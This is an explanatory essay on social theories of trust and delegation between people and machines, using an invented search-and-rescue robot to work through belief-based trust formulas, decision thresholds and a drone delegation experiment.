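# Social models of trust between people and machines: the intention to rely, delegation and its withdrawal

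## Trust, reliance and the human-machine team

A social model of trust is a theory of what one agent (the trustor) believes and wants when it leaves a task to another person or machine (the trustee). Researchers in management, cognitive science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have built such models, first of trust between colleagues and later of trust in software and robots.

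Ana coordinates a search in a damaged building. Her teams want to bring people out through a ground-floor corridor, which has to be surveyed first. She has a few minutes to decide whether to send a searcher or a small tracked robot with a camera. The searcher would do a more thorough job but would be working under a cracked ceiling. The robot has completed 18 of its last 20 surveys.

If a colleague asked Ana whether she trusts the robot, her answer could refer to an evaluation, a decision or an act. The evaluation is her belief that the robot can get down the corridor and will do so, which she can hold even when there is no building to search. The decision is to build the robot's survey into her plan, and is called the intention to rely. The act is sending the robot down the corridor and the searcher to the stairwell instead, so that if the survey fails, Ana has lost time she cannot get back.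 Both this act and the relation it creates between Ana and the robot are called delegation.

The three usually occur together, which is probably why people use one word for all of them, but they don't always. Ana may think highly of the robot and still send a person, because the harm from missing a survivor would be too great. If no human searchers are left, she may send a robot she thinks little of. She may also decide to send the robot but be unable to because the radio link fails. So an observer who only watches where the robot drives cannot infer Ana's opinion of it.

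Castelfranchi and Falcone's model is the best-developed of the social models. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they call trust the mental counterpart of delegation. In their account, the evaluation comes in degrees, but the decision to delegate is yes or no, depending on whether the person's trust is enough for the risk.

### What makes the model social

The quickest way to judge the robot would be to count its successes, which at eighteen out of twenty is 90 percent. Plenty of software handles trust this way. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, call this experience-based trust, a running value that a system computes from past dealings, as in online trade. Credentials-based trust is used mostly in computer security, where a user presents proof of identity to get access. Cognitive trust is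 the human kind, one agent's own judgement of whether another can complete a task, which may then lead it to rely on the other. A valid certificate would assure Ana that the robot is the fire service's machine, but she would not learn from it how well the robot copes with rubble.

Cognitive trust is social because the trustor reasons about the trustee as an agent with abilities and perhaps aims of its own. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the trustor needs a "theory of the mind" of the trustee, meaning a working picture of what the trustee can do, what it is trying to do and how firmly it will stick to that aim. The picture consists of separate beliefs, chiefly that the trustee can do the task, that it will do it, and that the trustor needs the trustee or is at least better off relying on it.

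Castelfranchi and Falcone were arguing against economists and game theorists. Diego Gambetta had defined trusting someone as thinking it likely enough that he will do something useful to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with him. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded from definitions like this that the word "trust" adds nothing, because economics already has probability and risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that Williamson would be right to drop the word if trust were only a subjective probability, but they deny that it is.

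In one of their arguments, a boy is accompanying an anxious father's daughter, and the father's son goes to the same school as the boy. The father asks his son what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, rather than how probable an assault is. He has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. A theory of trust that contains only the final probability cannot explain why he wants some information and ignores the rest.

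When the estimated chance of success is low, the way to improve it also depends on the cause. Suppose Ana gives two robots the same 60 percent chance of finishing the survey. One has weak tracks and may get stuck. The other drives well, but its software breaks off a survey whenever the battery falls below half. Having someone clear a path could help the first robot but not the second, which needs a change to its settings. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may make different choices at the same overall risk, depending on whether they doubt the trustee or the circumstances. Someone who has complete faith in a colleague but thinks the task impossible may choose differently from someone who thinks the task easy but the colleague unreliable.

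The robot's record is still useful. Castelfranchi and Falcone list personal experience as an important source of trust, alongside observation, reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and what other people report. They accept that trust can be rational even when it rests only on repeated experience, with no understanding of how the result comes about. Twenty surveys are a decent guide to a twenty-first of the same kind. But if the earlier corridors were dry and this one is flooded, Ana needs some idea of why the robot succeeded before, and she may learn more from the two failures than from the eighteen successes. A drawback of the richer model is that she has to make several judgements instead of one, and could get any of them wrong.

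### Where the definitions come from

Much of the later work starts from a definition of trust written for people in firms. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Mayer and colleagues had in mind companies that were removing supervisors. They cite a survey in which 27 percent of American companies were introducing, in some part of the organisation, self-directed teams that work without anyone standing by to check.

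Vulnerability distinguishes trust, under this definition, from predictability and cooperation. Staff can predict that a boss will always "shoot the messenger", and so they keep bad news to themselves instead of trusting him with it. An employee may also cooperate smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. A supervisor who would let an employee handle an important account risks nothing until she hands it over, and she does that only if her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation. Her trust depends on how able, well-meaning and principled she thinks the employee is, and on how readily she trusts people in general.

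The authors acknowledge that their model covers only one trustor and one trustee, in one direction, inside an organisation. The model also requires the trustor to perceive the trustee as acting with volition, a condition that matters more for robots. They write that a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain is taking a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Ana's robot falls somewhere between the colleague and the weather, and the 1995 definition does not settle whether relying on it counts as trust.

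Castelfranchi and Falcone came to the subject from artificial intelligence. They wrote *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998) for researchers on multi-agent systems (MAS), in which several autonomous agents deal with one another. They began with reliance on objects and tools and worked up to trust that draws on morality and reputation. They also proposed a number, the degree of trust, as the basis for deciding rationally whether to delegate. The 2000 paper took the argument to economists. In their book, *Trust Theory* (2010), they sought a general theory of trust and now treated information technology as "just an application" of it. They kept the methods of artificial intelligence because those methods require theorists to specify goals and beliefs exactly, which they thought would help a field with a "babel" of definitions.

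Huang and colleagues trace this theory back to Mayer and colleagues. In both accounts, the trustor accepts a risk for the sake of something it wants. The later theory is more permissive about the trustee. Only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, but it can trust any "agent or entity". The paper of 2000 covers only trustees that have minds, so the part of the theory most relevant to robots is the least developed there.

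The third definition comes from engineering. In 2004 Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed research on trust to help designers of imperfect automatic systems. They start with accidents. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators made the opposite error and undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. Lee and See use the established terms misuse for the first kind of error and disuse for the second, and they want trust to match what the machine can do.

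They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a human being, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Following the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Whether she does so also depends on her workload and her confidence in her own skill, so a researcher who treated switching it on as trust would confuse these factors with her opinion of the machine.

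The three accounts divide the ground in much the same way and attach the word "trust" at different points.

| | Evaluation | Decision | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | perceived ability, benevolence and integrity | willingness to be vulnerable, which they call trust | risk taking in the relationship |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | beliefs about the trustee, which they call trust | decision to trust | delegation |
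| Lee and See | beliefs and the attitude that rests on them, which they call trust | intention to rely | reliance |

The middle cell of the first row is a loose fit. Lee and See class the 1995 definition as treating trust as an intention, but Mayer and colleagues describe willingness as an attitude a person can hold without risking anything. On that reading, willingness comes before the decision, and the two definitions are closer than the classification makes them look.

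### From colleagues to robots

A theory about minds may apply to tracked robots partly because people respond to machines somewhat as they respond to each other. Lee and See cite experiments in which dominant users preferred software with firm wording ("You should definitely do this") and submissive users preferred tentative wording ("Perhaps you should do this"). Later reviews are more cautious. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) reports evidence that trust in technology may differ from trust in people, so a finding about trust between colleagues can at most suggest a hypothesis about trust in robots.

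Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely and no written procedure covers the situation. Huang and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, wrote with driverless cars and home robots in mind. They attribute a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot to the driver's over-reliance. They judge Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory particularly suitable for relations between humans and robots, although they found it lacking in formal rigour. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold, in their handbook chapter *Trust*, that trust extends to instruments and technologies as well as to people. Some philosophers object that one can only rely on a machine, not trust it.

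Ana, her searchers and the robot are a human-machine team, a group of people and artificial agents that depend on one another's actions to reach a shared goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that any joint plan involves trust if each party's success depends on what the other does. They reject the narrower usage of game theorists, who have tended to speak of trust only where the other party would gain by letting the trustor down. The National Academies committee adds that team members do not fully control one another, so coordination has to emerge from their interactions. It contrasts this with the older practice of dividing fixed functions between operator and machine, where it makes sense to measure trust by whether the operator relies on the machine or complies with it.

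Considering the whole team also changes which choices are sensible. The committee quotes Erin Chiou and John Lee, who observed in 2021 that it can be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, because the person can then attend to something more important. Ana's searcher would survey the corridor better than the robot, but Ana may still be right to send the robot if the searcher is needed more in the stairwell.

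When a robot drives down one corridor on command, Ana has one fairly simple thing to judge. If she instead gives it the whole floor, and it plans its own route, decides when a room is finished, and decides whether to turn back or call in a second robot, she is relying on dozens of choices that she could not have listed beforehand. Its record helps her less, because no two missions consist of the same steps. She has to judge it more by what she thinks it is trying to do.

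That picture can also go out of date while the robot is still at work. The National Academies committee warns that most research on trust assumes a shared goal, and that goals may diverge when conditions change fast. People may also come to distrust a machine that is performing well because it acts on more information than they have. If the robot skips a room because a sensor elsewhere has picked up gas, Ana sees only a gap in the survey. For such reasons the committee wants researchers to study trust as a process that runs over many interactions, not only as a factor in a single choice to rely or comply. The committee labels much of this as its own judgement. It was setting out a research programme, and had few experiments with machines that plan for themselves to draw on.

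## The beliefs that make up trust

Ana wants to know whether people can leave through the corridor, so she needs the robot to drive along it with its camera on. Trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense always involves a result that the trustor wants and an action by the trustee that should produce it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) list seven beliefs that a trustor holds about the action and the result. They were thinking of trustees with minds, so some of the beliefs must be adapted to fit a tracked robot.

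### Seven beliefs about one robot

The competence belief is that the trustee can do the task and is of some use for the trustor's goal. Ana holds this belief if she thinks the robot can cross the rubble and film the ceiling clearly enough for an engineer to assess it. In thick smoke an ordinary camera would record only grey, so she would lose the belief even though the robot could still drive as well as before.

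The disposition belief is that the trustee will act. For a simple machine, this belief depends mostly on how predictably the machine behaves. If the robot's controller hangs at start-up one morning in five, Ana may not count on a survey today, even if she has seen the robot cross worse rubble than this.

The dependence belief concerns Ana's own position more than the robot's qualities. A trustor's dependence is strong if she needs the trustee, and weak if she could manage without it but is better off relying on it. Ana's dependence is weak as long as a searcher is free to go, and strong once all the searchers are in the stairwell. If a fixed camera already shows her the whole corridor, she doesn't depend on the robot at all. She may still think as highly of it as before, but she has no reason to give it the task.

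The fulfilment belief is that the result will come about, thanks to the trustee. It can be false even when the beliefs about competence and disposition are true. Suppose the danger is a cracked beam hidden above the ceiling panels. The robot can and will drive down the corridor, but Ana still won't know whether people can use it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this belief "trust that", as opposed to trust in somebody, and point out that a person can have it without knowing what will cause the result. Ana might feel sure that someone will have checked the corridor by noon without knowing who.

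The remaining beliefs are about the trustee's mind. The willingness belief is that the trustee has decided and intends to do the task. A robot probably comes closest to this when its control software has set the survey as its current job, although philosophers dispute whether that counts as an intention. If the robot has confirmed Ana's message but queued the survey behind a battery check, she would be wrong to plan as though the survey had started.

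The persistence belief is that the trustee's intention is stable, meaning that the trustee has no serious conflict about the task and is not erratic by nature. Ana could not hold this belief if a second operator were likely to call the robot away halfway down the corridor.

Finally, the self-confidence belief is that the trustee knows it can do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone remark that it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself. For a robot, this confidence could depend on a setting. A robot 55 centimetres wide, for example, might reach a 60-centimetre gap between two fallen cabinets. Ana knows from training that it fits, but its route planner rejects any gap under 65 centimetres, so the robot turns round.

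Some of the seven beliefs overlap. Willingness and persistence are what disposition means for an agent with intentions. A lack of self-confidence probably matters because it reduces willingness, since an agent that thinks it can't do something seldom sets out to do it. Fulfilment depends partly on the state of the corridor, which is not a separate item on the list.

### The robot and the corridor

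Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish internal from external trust. Internal trust is trust in the trustee itself and rests on beliefs about its competence and disposition. External trust concerns the circumstances, meaning the opportunities and resources the trustee will find and the absence of interference. When a robot is sent down a corridor, trust that its tracks will grip is internal, while trust that the radio link will hold and the ceiling will stay up is external.

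A trustor can improve the external side by setting up protections and guarantees, keeping obstacles away, or providing rules and infrastructure. To improve the internal side, she has to work on the trustee's skill, motivation, beliefs or confidence. Ana could place a radio relay at the corner or ask the crew next door to stop drilling, but a technician would have to change the route planner's 65-centimetre rule.

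A trustor needs less trust in the trustee when the surroundings are safe, and she can accept worse surroundings and less monitoring when she trusts the trustee strongly. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to saying that safeguards replace trust in such cases, because they regard confidence in the safeguards as another facet of trust. If Ana clips a recovery cable to the robot, for example, she needs less trust in its tracks, but she is now also trusting the cable.

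The border between the two is blurred, as the paper partly acknowledges when it counts a trustee's ability to notice opportunities and deal with obstacles as part of the trust in that trustee. For example, a robot that can push a chair aside has, in effect, a clearer corridor than one that cannot.

### A number built from the beliefs

Many researchers had put numbers on trust before 2000, often without defining it first, and Castelfranchi and Falcone thought the results arbitrary. They compute the degree of trust from how certain the trustor is of her beliefs:

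degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will-do

will-do = intends × persists

Opportunity is the external factor and the others are internal. Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how credible the trustor finds the corresponding belief. For trustees with intentions, will-do divides into intending and persisting.

In an invented example, Ana puts the chance that the corridor will let the robot through at 0.8 and her belief in the robot's ability at 0.9. She is 0.95 sure that the robot has taken on the survey and 0.9 sure that it will stick to it. The will-do factor is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the degree of trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.855 ≈ 0.616.

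Multiplying four fairly high beliefs therefore gives only a middling degree of trust. When every factor is below 1, the product is smaller than the smallest of them, and a single zero makes it zero. Multiplication seems right for a task in which everything has to go well, because an average would give a fairly high score to a robot with perfect skill and a perfect corridor but no chance of starting.

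Ana can also use the formula to see which improvement would raise her trust most. Making sure that the corridor was passable would raise it to 0.77, while making either the robot's ability or its persistence certain would raise it only to 0.684. She can also calculate how much better the robot must be to make up for worse surroundings. To reach a trust of 0.7, she needs the internal factors to multiply to about 0.74 if the opportunity is 0.95, but to 0.875 if it is 0.8.

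The formula omits dependence and self-confidence. Omitting dependence makes sense, because needing the robot more doesn't make it more likely to succeed. Ana's decision depends on both the resulting number and how much risk she will accept.

One difficulty with the inputs is that a belief's credibility combines two judgments in one number. Castelfranchi and Falcone say it expresses both how probable the trustor thinks the fact is and how far she trusts the belief itself. Ana might give the robot's ability a 0.7 because she has often watched it get stuck, or because the manufacturer's brochure promises 0.9 and she doesn't quite believe brochures. She should find out more in the second case, but the number is the same in both. Castelfranchi and Falcone find a similar fault in the single probability.

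The other difficulty is that Ana may count the same failures twice. The robot has completed 18 of 20 surveys, a success rate of 0.9, but the two failures may have been due to a blocked door or a flat battery. If she uses 0.9 as the figure for ability and then multiplies it by separate figures for the corridor and for persistence, she marks the robot down twice for those failures. Part of the drop from 0.9 to 0.616 could be justified if this corridor is worse than the earlier ones, but otherwise it results from the double counting.

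### When the factors depend on one another

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the factors are independent, so learning about one would not change Ana's view of the others. If the figures are ordinary probabilities, their product gives the chance that everything goes well only when the factors are independent, and it is easy to find a case where they are not.

A robot might turn back when its battery falls below half. Rubble forces it into detours that drain the battery, so its persistence depends on the corridor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it always finishes in a clear corridor and gives up half the time in a cluttered one. If the chance of a clear corridor is 0.8, its overall persistence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the figure Ana used. But the survey can succeed only in a clear corridor, where this robot never gives up, so she should have used 1 for persistence. The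 chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.684, not 0.616. If she wanted at least 0.65 before sending the robot, she would have held it back because of the formula when she should have sent it.

The error can also go the other way. A robot that drives faster in clear corridors and sometimes overheats there might have the same overall persistence of 0.9 but a lower persistence when the corridor is clear, which is the only case that matters here.

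Ana can repair the calculation by estimating the probabilities in order, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. She estimates how likely the corridor is to be clear, then how likely the robot is to be able to survey it, to start, and to finish. Multiplying these estimates is correct however the factors influence one another. But a persistence of 1 now holds only for clear corridors, so she can't assume the robot will be as persistent in the next building.

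Castelfranchi and Falcone had themselves given a reason to doubt independence when they counted the ability to create opportunities as part of trust in the trustee. But the theory doesn't depend on the multiplication. *Trust Theory* has a chapter on an implementation with fuzzy values. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, uses a logic that distinguishes plausible from certain beliefs, and applies it to the trustor's expectations about the trustee's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness. It also defines comparative trust.

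### Whether the word adds anything

It may seem odd that opponents of the subjective-probability view should end up multiplying credibilities. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, aimed his case for dropping the word at definitions like Gambetta's. (Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him at length, but give his book of 1985 as the source of words that come from this article.)

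One of Williamson's examples came from the sociologist James Coleman. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, which lent him £200,000 without a contract. Coleman called this trust, but he explained it as a bet that a rational person makes when the odds of winning are good enough for the sums at stake. Williamson replied that Hambros lent the money because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him. That explanation made the idea of trust unnecessary, and Williamson reserved the word for special relations between family, friends and lovers.

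Researchers argued about this for years. Möllering, introducing a special issue on the subject two decades later, analysed citations in 432 articles.

Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that a theory is only economical relative to a purpose. Williamson could claim that economists don't need the word "trust", but he made the claim in general and took his examples from sociology. Castelfranchi and Falcone also object that his framework doesn't show where the probability comes from, so someone who knew only the probability could do little to raise it. Training, friendship, a promise or a contract can each raise the chance that someone will perform. Economists can treat some of these as incentives, but that leaves out skill and self-confidence and doesn't explain how learning of a norm changes what a person wants.

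Figures make their argument about equal probabilities easier to judge. Imagine two robots, each with a will-do factor of 0.9. One is a new model that climbs badly but works in a fairly clear corridor, so its opportunity is 0.95 and its ability 0.7. The other climbs well but works under a loose ceiling, so its opportunity is 0.7 and its ability 0.95. Multiplying the three factors gives a trust of 0.599 for each robot. Now suppose Ana has a crew for half an hour. If the crew props up the loose ceiling and raises the opportunity there to 0.95, trust in the good climber rises to 0.81. In the other corridor, the crew could raise trust in the bad climber to 0.63 at most, because that robot needs better tracks. Ana could not tell from the figure 0.599 alone where to send the crew.

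This seems to me a good argument against relying on a single number, and a much weaker one against probability.

A statistician would estimate Ana's chance of success if the crew props up the ceiling, if she swaps the robot, and if she does nothing. The chance if she does nothing is the same for both robots, but the other two differ. To estimate them, the statistician has to know the causes, which Castelfranchi and Falcone say a trustor must think about. But the statistician then treats the causes as further probabilities, much as Castelfranchi and Falcone do in their own formula. Williamson could accept all of this and call it careful risk assessment.

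The claim that people facing equal risk choose differently, even when they see no remedy, is psychological. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that different personalities or rules of thumb might produce such choices, but they report no experiment.

*Trust Theory* adds the case of a service that is certain to be delivered but very bad. Ana might be 99 percent sure that an old robot will deliver its usual blurred film. Gambetta could answer that his definition requires the action to be beneficial, or at least harmless. But benefit comes in degrees, and a probability of success means little until someone specifies how good a film must be to count as a success. *Can We See It?*, part of an open textbook on computational trust, argues more briefly that trust is not probabilistic because people who trust each other don't flip a coin every morning. This argument is mistaken, because a subjective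 probability measures how sure the trustor is and does not imply that the trustee acts at random.

Cohen (2014) raises a more awkward objection in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, where he separates what trust is from the reasons people have for it. He argues that if trust is a positive expectation about what someone will do, it is a form of calculated risk, whatever the expectation rests on, and Williamson is right that the word "trust" is redundant. He applies this argument to Mayer and colleagues as well as to Gambetta. By the same reasoning, the seven beliefs would be grounds for taking a calculated risk.

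Cohen proposes that trusting someone means relying on their commitment to do something. A firm that deals without a contract is trusting its partner if it does so because the partner has given its word, but betting if it does so because the partner stands to profit, although an outsider would see no difference. This definition captures a distinction that a probability cannot, but it excludes Ana's robot, which has made no commitment to anyone. Castelfranchi and Falcone can't easily adopt it because they want a notion that covers tools as well as people. In a 2020 handbook chapter, they still argue that trust needs a "non-reductive definition" and involves more than one mental state.

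### An experiment with a simulated drone

Psychologists can at least test whether people form separate beliefs of this kind about a machine. For *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play a game with a simulated drone. In each round the player could let the drone choose between two locations, or give up some points to choose for it. Half the players believed they were dealing with a robot and half believed another person was flying the drone, but software made the choices in both groups.

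Each player had one of four drones, which differed in ability and in how much risk they took. The capable drones always succeeded in clear weather, and succeeded 83 percent of the time in rain and 66 percent in thunderstorms. The weak ones succeeded 66 percent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Bold drones chose the location with more targets even if failure was likely, while cautious drones chose the safer one.

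The players first did five search missions and saw how each turned out. They then did a mapping task and a firefighting task without seeing the results, so they had to go by what they had learned from the searches. The mapping task required the same skill in bad weather but offered a choice between accuracy and coverage. The firefighting task required a new skill but involved the same attitude to risk.

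On a scale from 0 to 1, players rated the capable drones' ability at 0.52 on average and the weak drones' at 0.29. They rated the bold drones' risk appetite at 0.66 and the cautious drones' at 0.42. At the end, they had to identify which of the four drones they had been given. Between 52.5 and 70 percent of the robot group answered correctly, depending on the drone, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

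The judgements of ability and intention overlapped somewhat. Drones with the same ability differed by about 0.08 in their ability ratings. The weak, cautious drone was the hardest to recognise, probably because it kept to good weather and so succeeded fairly often. Among players who thought a person was flying it, 52.5 percent took it for the capable, cautious drone and only 25 percent identified it correctly. If a trustee's choices affect how able it looks, Ana will find it hard to use the same record to estimate its ability and intention separately.

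Xie and colleagues also predicted that judgements of ability would carry over better from searching to mapping, and judgements of risk appetite better from searching to firefighting, because each pair of tasks was alike in the relevant way. Ability ratings shifted by 0.14 on average between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Ratings of risk appetite shifted by 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. The differences between the two shifts were in the predicted direction and statistically significant for both judgements, but the difference for ability is small.

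The researchers fitted a statistical model to the robot group's choices to find out what led players to delegate. Players were more likely to delegate to a drone they thought capable. Those who preferred the risky option delegated more to a drone that seemed bold, while those who preferred the safe option delegated less to it. The researchers compared models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. Lower scores are better. A model based only on the players' overall trust ratings scored 82 points worse than the full model. Leaving out intention worsened the score by 84 points, and leaving out capability worsened it by 39.

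This supports the view that people use more than one judgement when they delegate, but it tests only part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's list. "Intention" in this experiment meant what the drone was aiming for. None of the drones refused a mission or gave up halfway, so the experiment didn't test willingness or persistence. The statistical model added the influences together, so it didn't test the product formula either. The results also don't do much to challenge Williamson's view, because a cautious player who takes over from a bold drone may simply prefer the safer gamble, a preference economists have a standard way of describing. The answers date from 2019, and people's expectations of autonomous machines may have changed since.

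Xie and colleagues found that players who believed a person was flying the drone reported more trust than players who believed a robot was flying it. The first group also thought the drone's decisions were more like their own. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they delegated.

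## The intention to rely

The players in the drone experiment may have reported more trust without delegating more often because a decision to rely, unlike trust, does not come in degrees. Ana either sends her robot or doesn't, so trusting it more changes what she does only if her trust passes a threshold.

### Where the threshold lies

To find Ana's threshold, suppose that a usable film of the corridor is worth 10 points to her and that a failed survey costs her 8, mostly in lost time. Sending a searcher is worth 3, once she has allowed for the cracked ceiling and the work the searcher would leave undone. All three figures are invented. If p is the robot's chance of success, sending it is worth

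10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

which is more than 3 when p is above 11/18, or 0.611. Ana's degree of trust in the robot, which she got by multiplying her separate beliefs, was 0.616. If she takes that as the chance of success, sending the robot is worth about 3.1, so she should send it, but only just.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a failed survey were 9 points instead of 8, Ana's threshold would be 12/19, or 0.632, and she would send the searcher even though her opinion of the robot had not changed.

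Ana's intention to rely on the robot also depends on her other options, which Castelfranchi and Falcone's simple rule leaves out. Their rule is to delegate when the risk the trustor accepts in case of failure is smaller than the expected utility of success. One way to read this for Ana is 10p > 8(1 − p), which requires only that p is above 0.444. A robot with an even chance of success would meet this condition, but sending it would be worth just 1 point, less than sending the searcher. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that their full equation takes the alternatives into account.

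In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed a narrower definition of trust, in which people trust only when they stand to lose more if their expectation fails than they gain if it comes true. Castelfranchi and Falcone find this cut-off arbitrary, because even a small risk calls for some trust, though a greater risk calls for more. The definition also gives conflicting answers in Ana's case. She gains 10 if the robot succeeds and loses 8 if it fails, so she would not be trusting it. But compared with sending the searcher, she gains 7 if the robot succeeds and loses 11 if it fails, so she would be.

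Ana could look for more evidence before she decides. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise stopping when the loss from gathering another piece of evidence would exceed its value to the decision. Suppose a crew member could look through a window and tell her for certain whether the robot can get through. Ana thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it can't. If the crew member reports that it can't, she would send the searcher and get 3 points instead of −8, so the look is worth 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 points. If she would lose more than that by waiting for the report, she should decide without it.

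### A cap on damage

Castelfranchi and Falcone think weighing chances against payoffs is not always enough, because a trustor may find some harms so bad that she won't risk them, however unlikely they are and however much she could gain. Their model therefore includes a threshold for "acceptable damage", and they think good artificial decision makers should probably have one too.

Suppose that in a second corridor, a temporary prop holds up the ceiling over trapped people. A searcher could step round the prop, but the robot would have to squeeze past it, with a 0.95 chance of getting through. If the robot fails, it knocks the prop over, which loses 40 points. Sending it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points, well above the searcher's 3. But if Ana won't risk any loss greater than 20, she has to send the searcher. She would therefore refuse to rely on a robot she trusts at 0.95 in this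 corridor, even though she would rely on one she trusts at 0.616 in the first.

Ana's cap is a separate rule, and putting a higher figure on the collapse could not fully replace it. A loss of more than 130 points would lead her to the same choice without a cap. But if the robot's chance of success were 0.999, the loss would have to exceed 6,990, and no finite loss would rule out the robot at every chance of success short of certainty.

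Taken literally, a cap on harm is too strict. The battery of the robot in the first corridor could catch fire and burn the building down, though this is very unlikely. If Ana counted every harm she could imagine, she could not send a robot or a searcher anywhere. She has to ignore the least likely harms, so she still has to consider probability. A cap seems most useful for plausible harms whose probability nobody on the scene can estimate.

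### From preference to intention

So far, Ana only prefers sending the robot to sending the searcher. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong preference, because it settles what a person will do rather than being one influence among several. Once Ana intends to send the robot, she stops weighing the options and starts working out how to send it. She also rules out plans that would conflict with sending it, and doesn't normally reopen the question unless something important changes. According to Bratman, people form intentions because they have too little time to deliberate afresh at every moment and need to coordinate their actions over time and with other people.

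Once Ana intends to rely on the robot, she can plan around a film it hasn't made yet. She sends the searcher to the stairwell and asks the engineer to be at the monitor in fifteen minutes. She has the evacuees gather near the corridor, which would be a waste of time if she expected no survey. When another team asks to stack stretchers in the corridor, she refuses without recalculating anything, because the stretchers would block the robot.

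Ana needs this kind of stability because her margin is so small. If a little dust lowered her confidence in the corridor from 0.80 to 0.79, her trust would fall to 0.608, below the threshold. If she acted on every such change, she would keep recalling the robot and fetching the searcher back from the stairwell. Changing course takes time and effort, so the level of trust at which she should stop a survey can be lower than the level she needed to start it.

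Ana can decide only her own part of the plan. She cannot intend the robot's survey as she intends her own call to the engineer, so she supposes the robot will do it and plans accordingly. She may do so without being convinced that it will, since 0.616 is well below certainty.

### Whether one can decide to trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision like this can amount to trust if the person is in doubt. Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), discusses an exercise from drama classes. A student closes her eyes in the middle of a circle of classmates, who spin her round until she loses her bearings. She then falls backwards for them to catch her. His argument runs roughly like this:

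1. A student who is very unsure whether the others will catch her can still decide to let herself fall. This feels like deciding to trust them, and Holton takes the feeling at face value.
2. Her reason may be that trust would help the group work together. Nobody can adopt a belief for a reason like that.
3. She can therefore decide to trust her classmates without believing that they will catch her.

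For Holton, trusting people means relying on them while treating them as responsible agents and being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes his example of a shopkeeper who learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft. The shopkeeper seems able to decide whether to trust the employee with the till.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, agrees that the student can decide to fall and that trust involves a risk of betrayal. But she argues that a person in serious doubt does not fully trust:

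1. To trust people to do something is to believe, in a trusting way, that they will do it. One trusts them only as far as one believes this.
2. A person can believe something only for reasons that she takes to bear on whether it is true.
3. The benefits of trust for the group do not bear on whether the classmates will catch the student.
4. Those benefits therefore cannot be her reasons for trusting them, although they can be good reasons for falling.

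Hieronymi calls what the doubtful student does "entrusting". She defends the second premise by asking which question a person answers when a reason convinces them. If the student is convinced that believing in her classmates would be useful, she has answered whether the belief is useful, but not whether they will catch her.

The first premise is the contentious one, and Hieronymi supports it with examples. In one, two people have agreed to meet for dinner. One hears that the other's friends are holding a celebration that evening and doubts that he will come, but goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears about the doubts, he could reasonably complain that they showed a lack of trust, even though his companion relied on him.

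In another example, a woman tells a friend a secret and he gives it away. If she was sure of him, he has betrayed her faith in him as well as the secret. If she doubted him and told him only because friends ought to trust each other, she can console herself that she knowingly took a risk. Hieronymi concludes that in the second case there was less trust for him to betray.

People also say that someone who hands a precious thing to a person of doubtful character is trusting him a great deal. Hieronymi accepts this as a looser sense of the word, in which trust is measured by how much betrayal a person risks. She presents her own sense as a refinement of ordinary usage, so the examples don't prove Holton's usage wrong.

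The two also disagree about trusting what someone says. Suppose a friend is accused of a serious mistake and says she didn't make it. Holton thinks you can decide to trust her to speak sincerely and knowledgeably, and so come to believe her. Hieronymi replies that if you know you believe her only because you decided to for the sake of the friendship, you also know that your belief has no support, and a rational person would then lose it. You could still act as though she were innocent. Hieronymi's position seems stronger, because believing a person's word, unlike falling backwards, involves no separate act that you could decide to perform.

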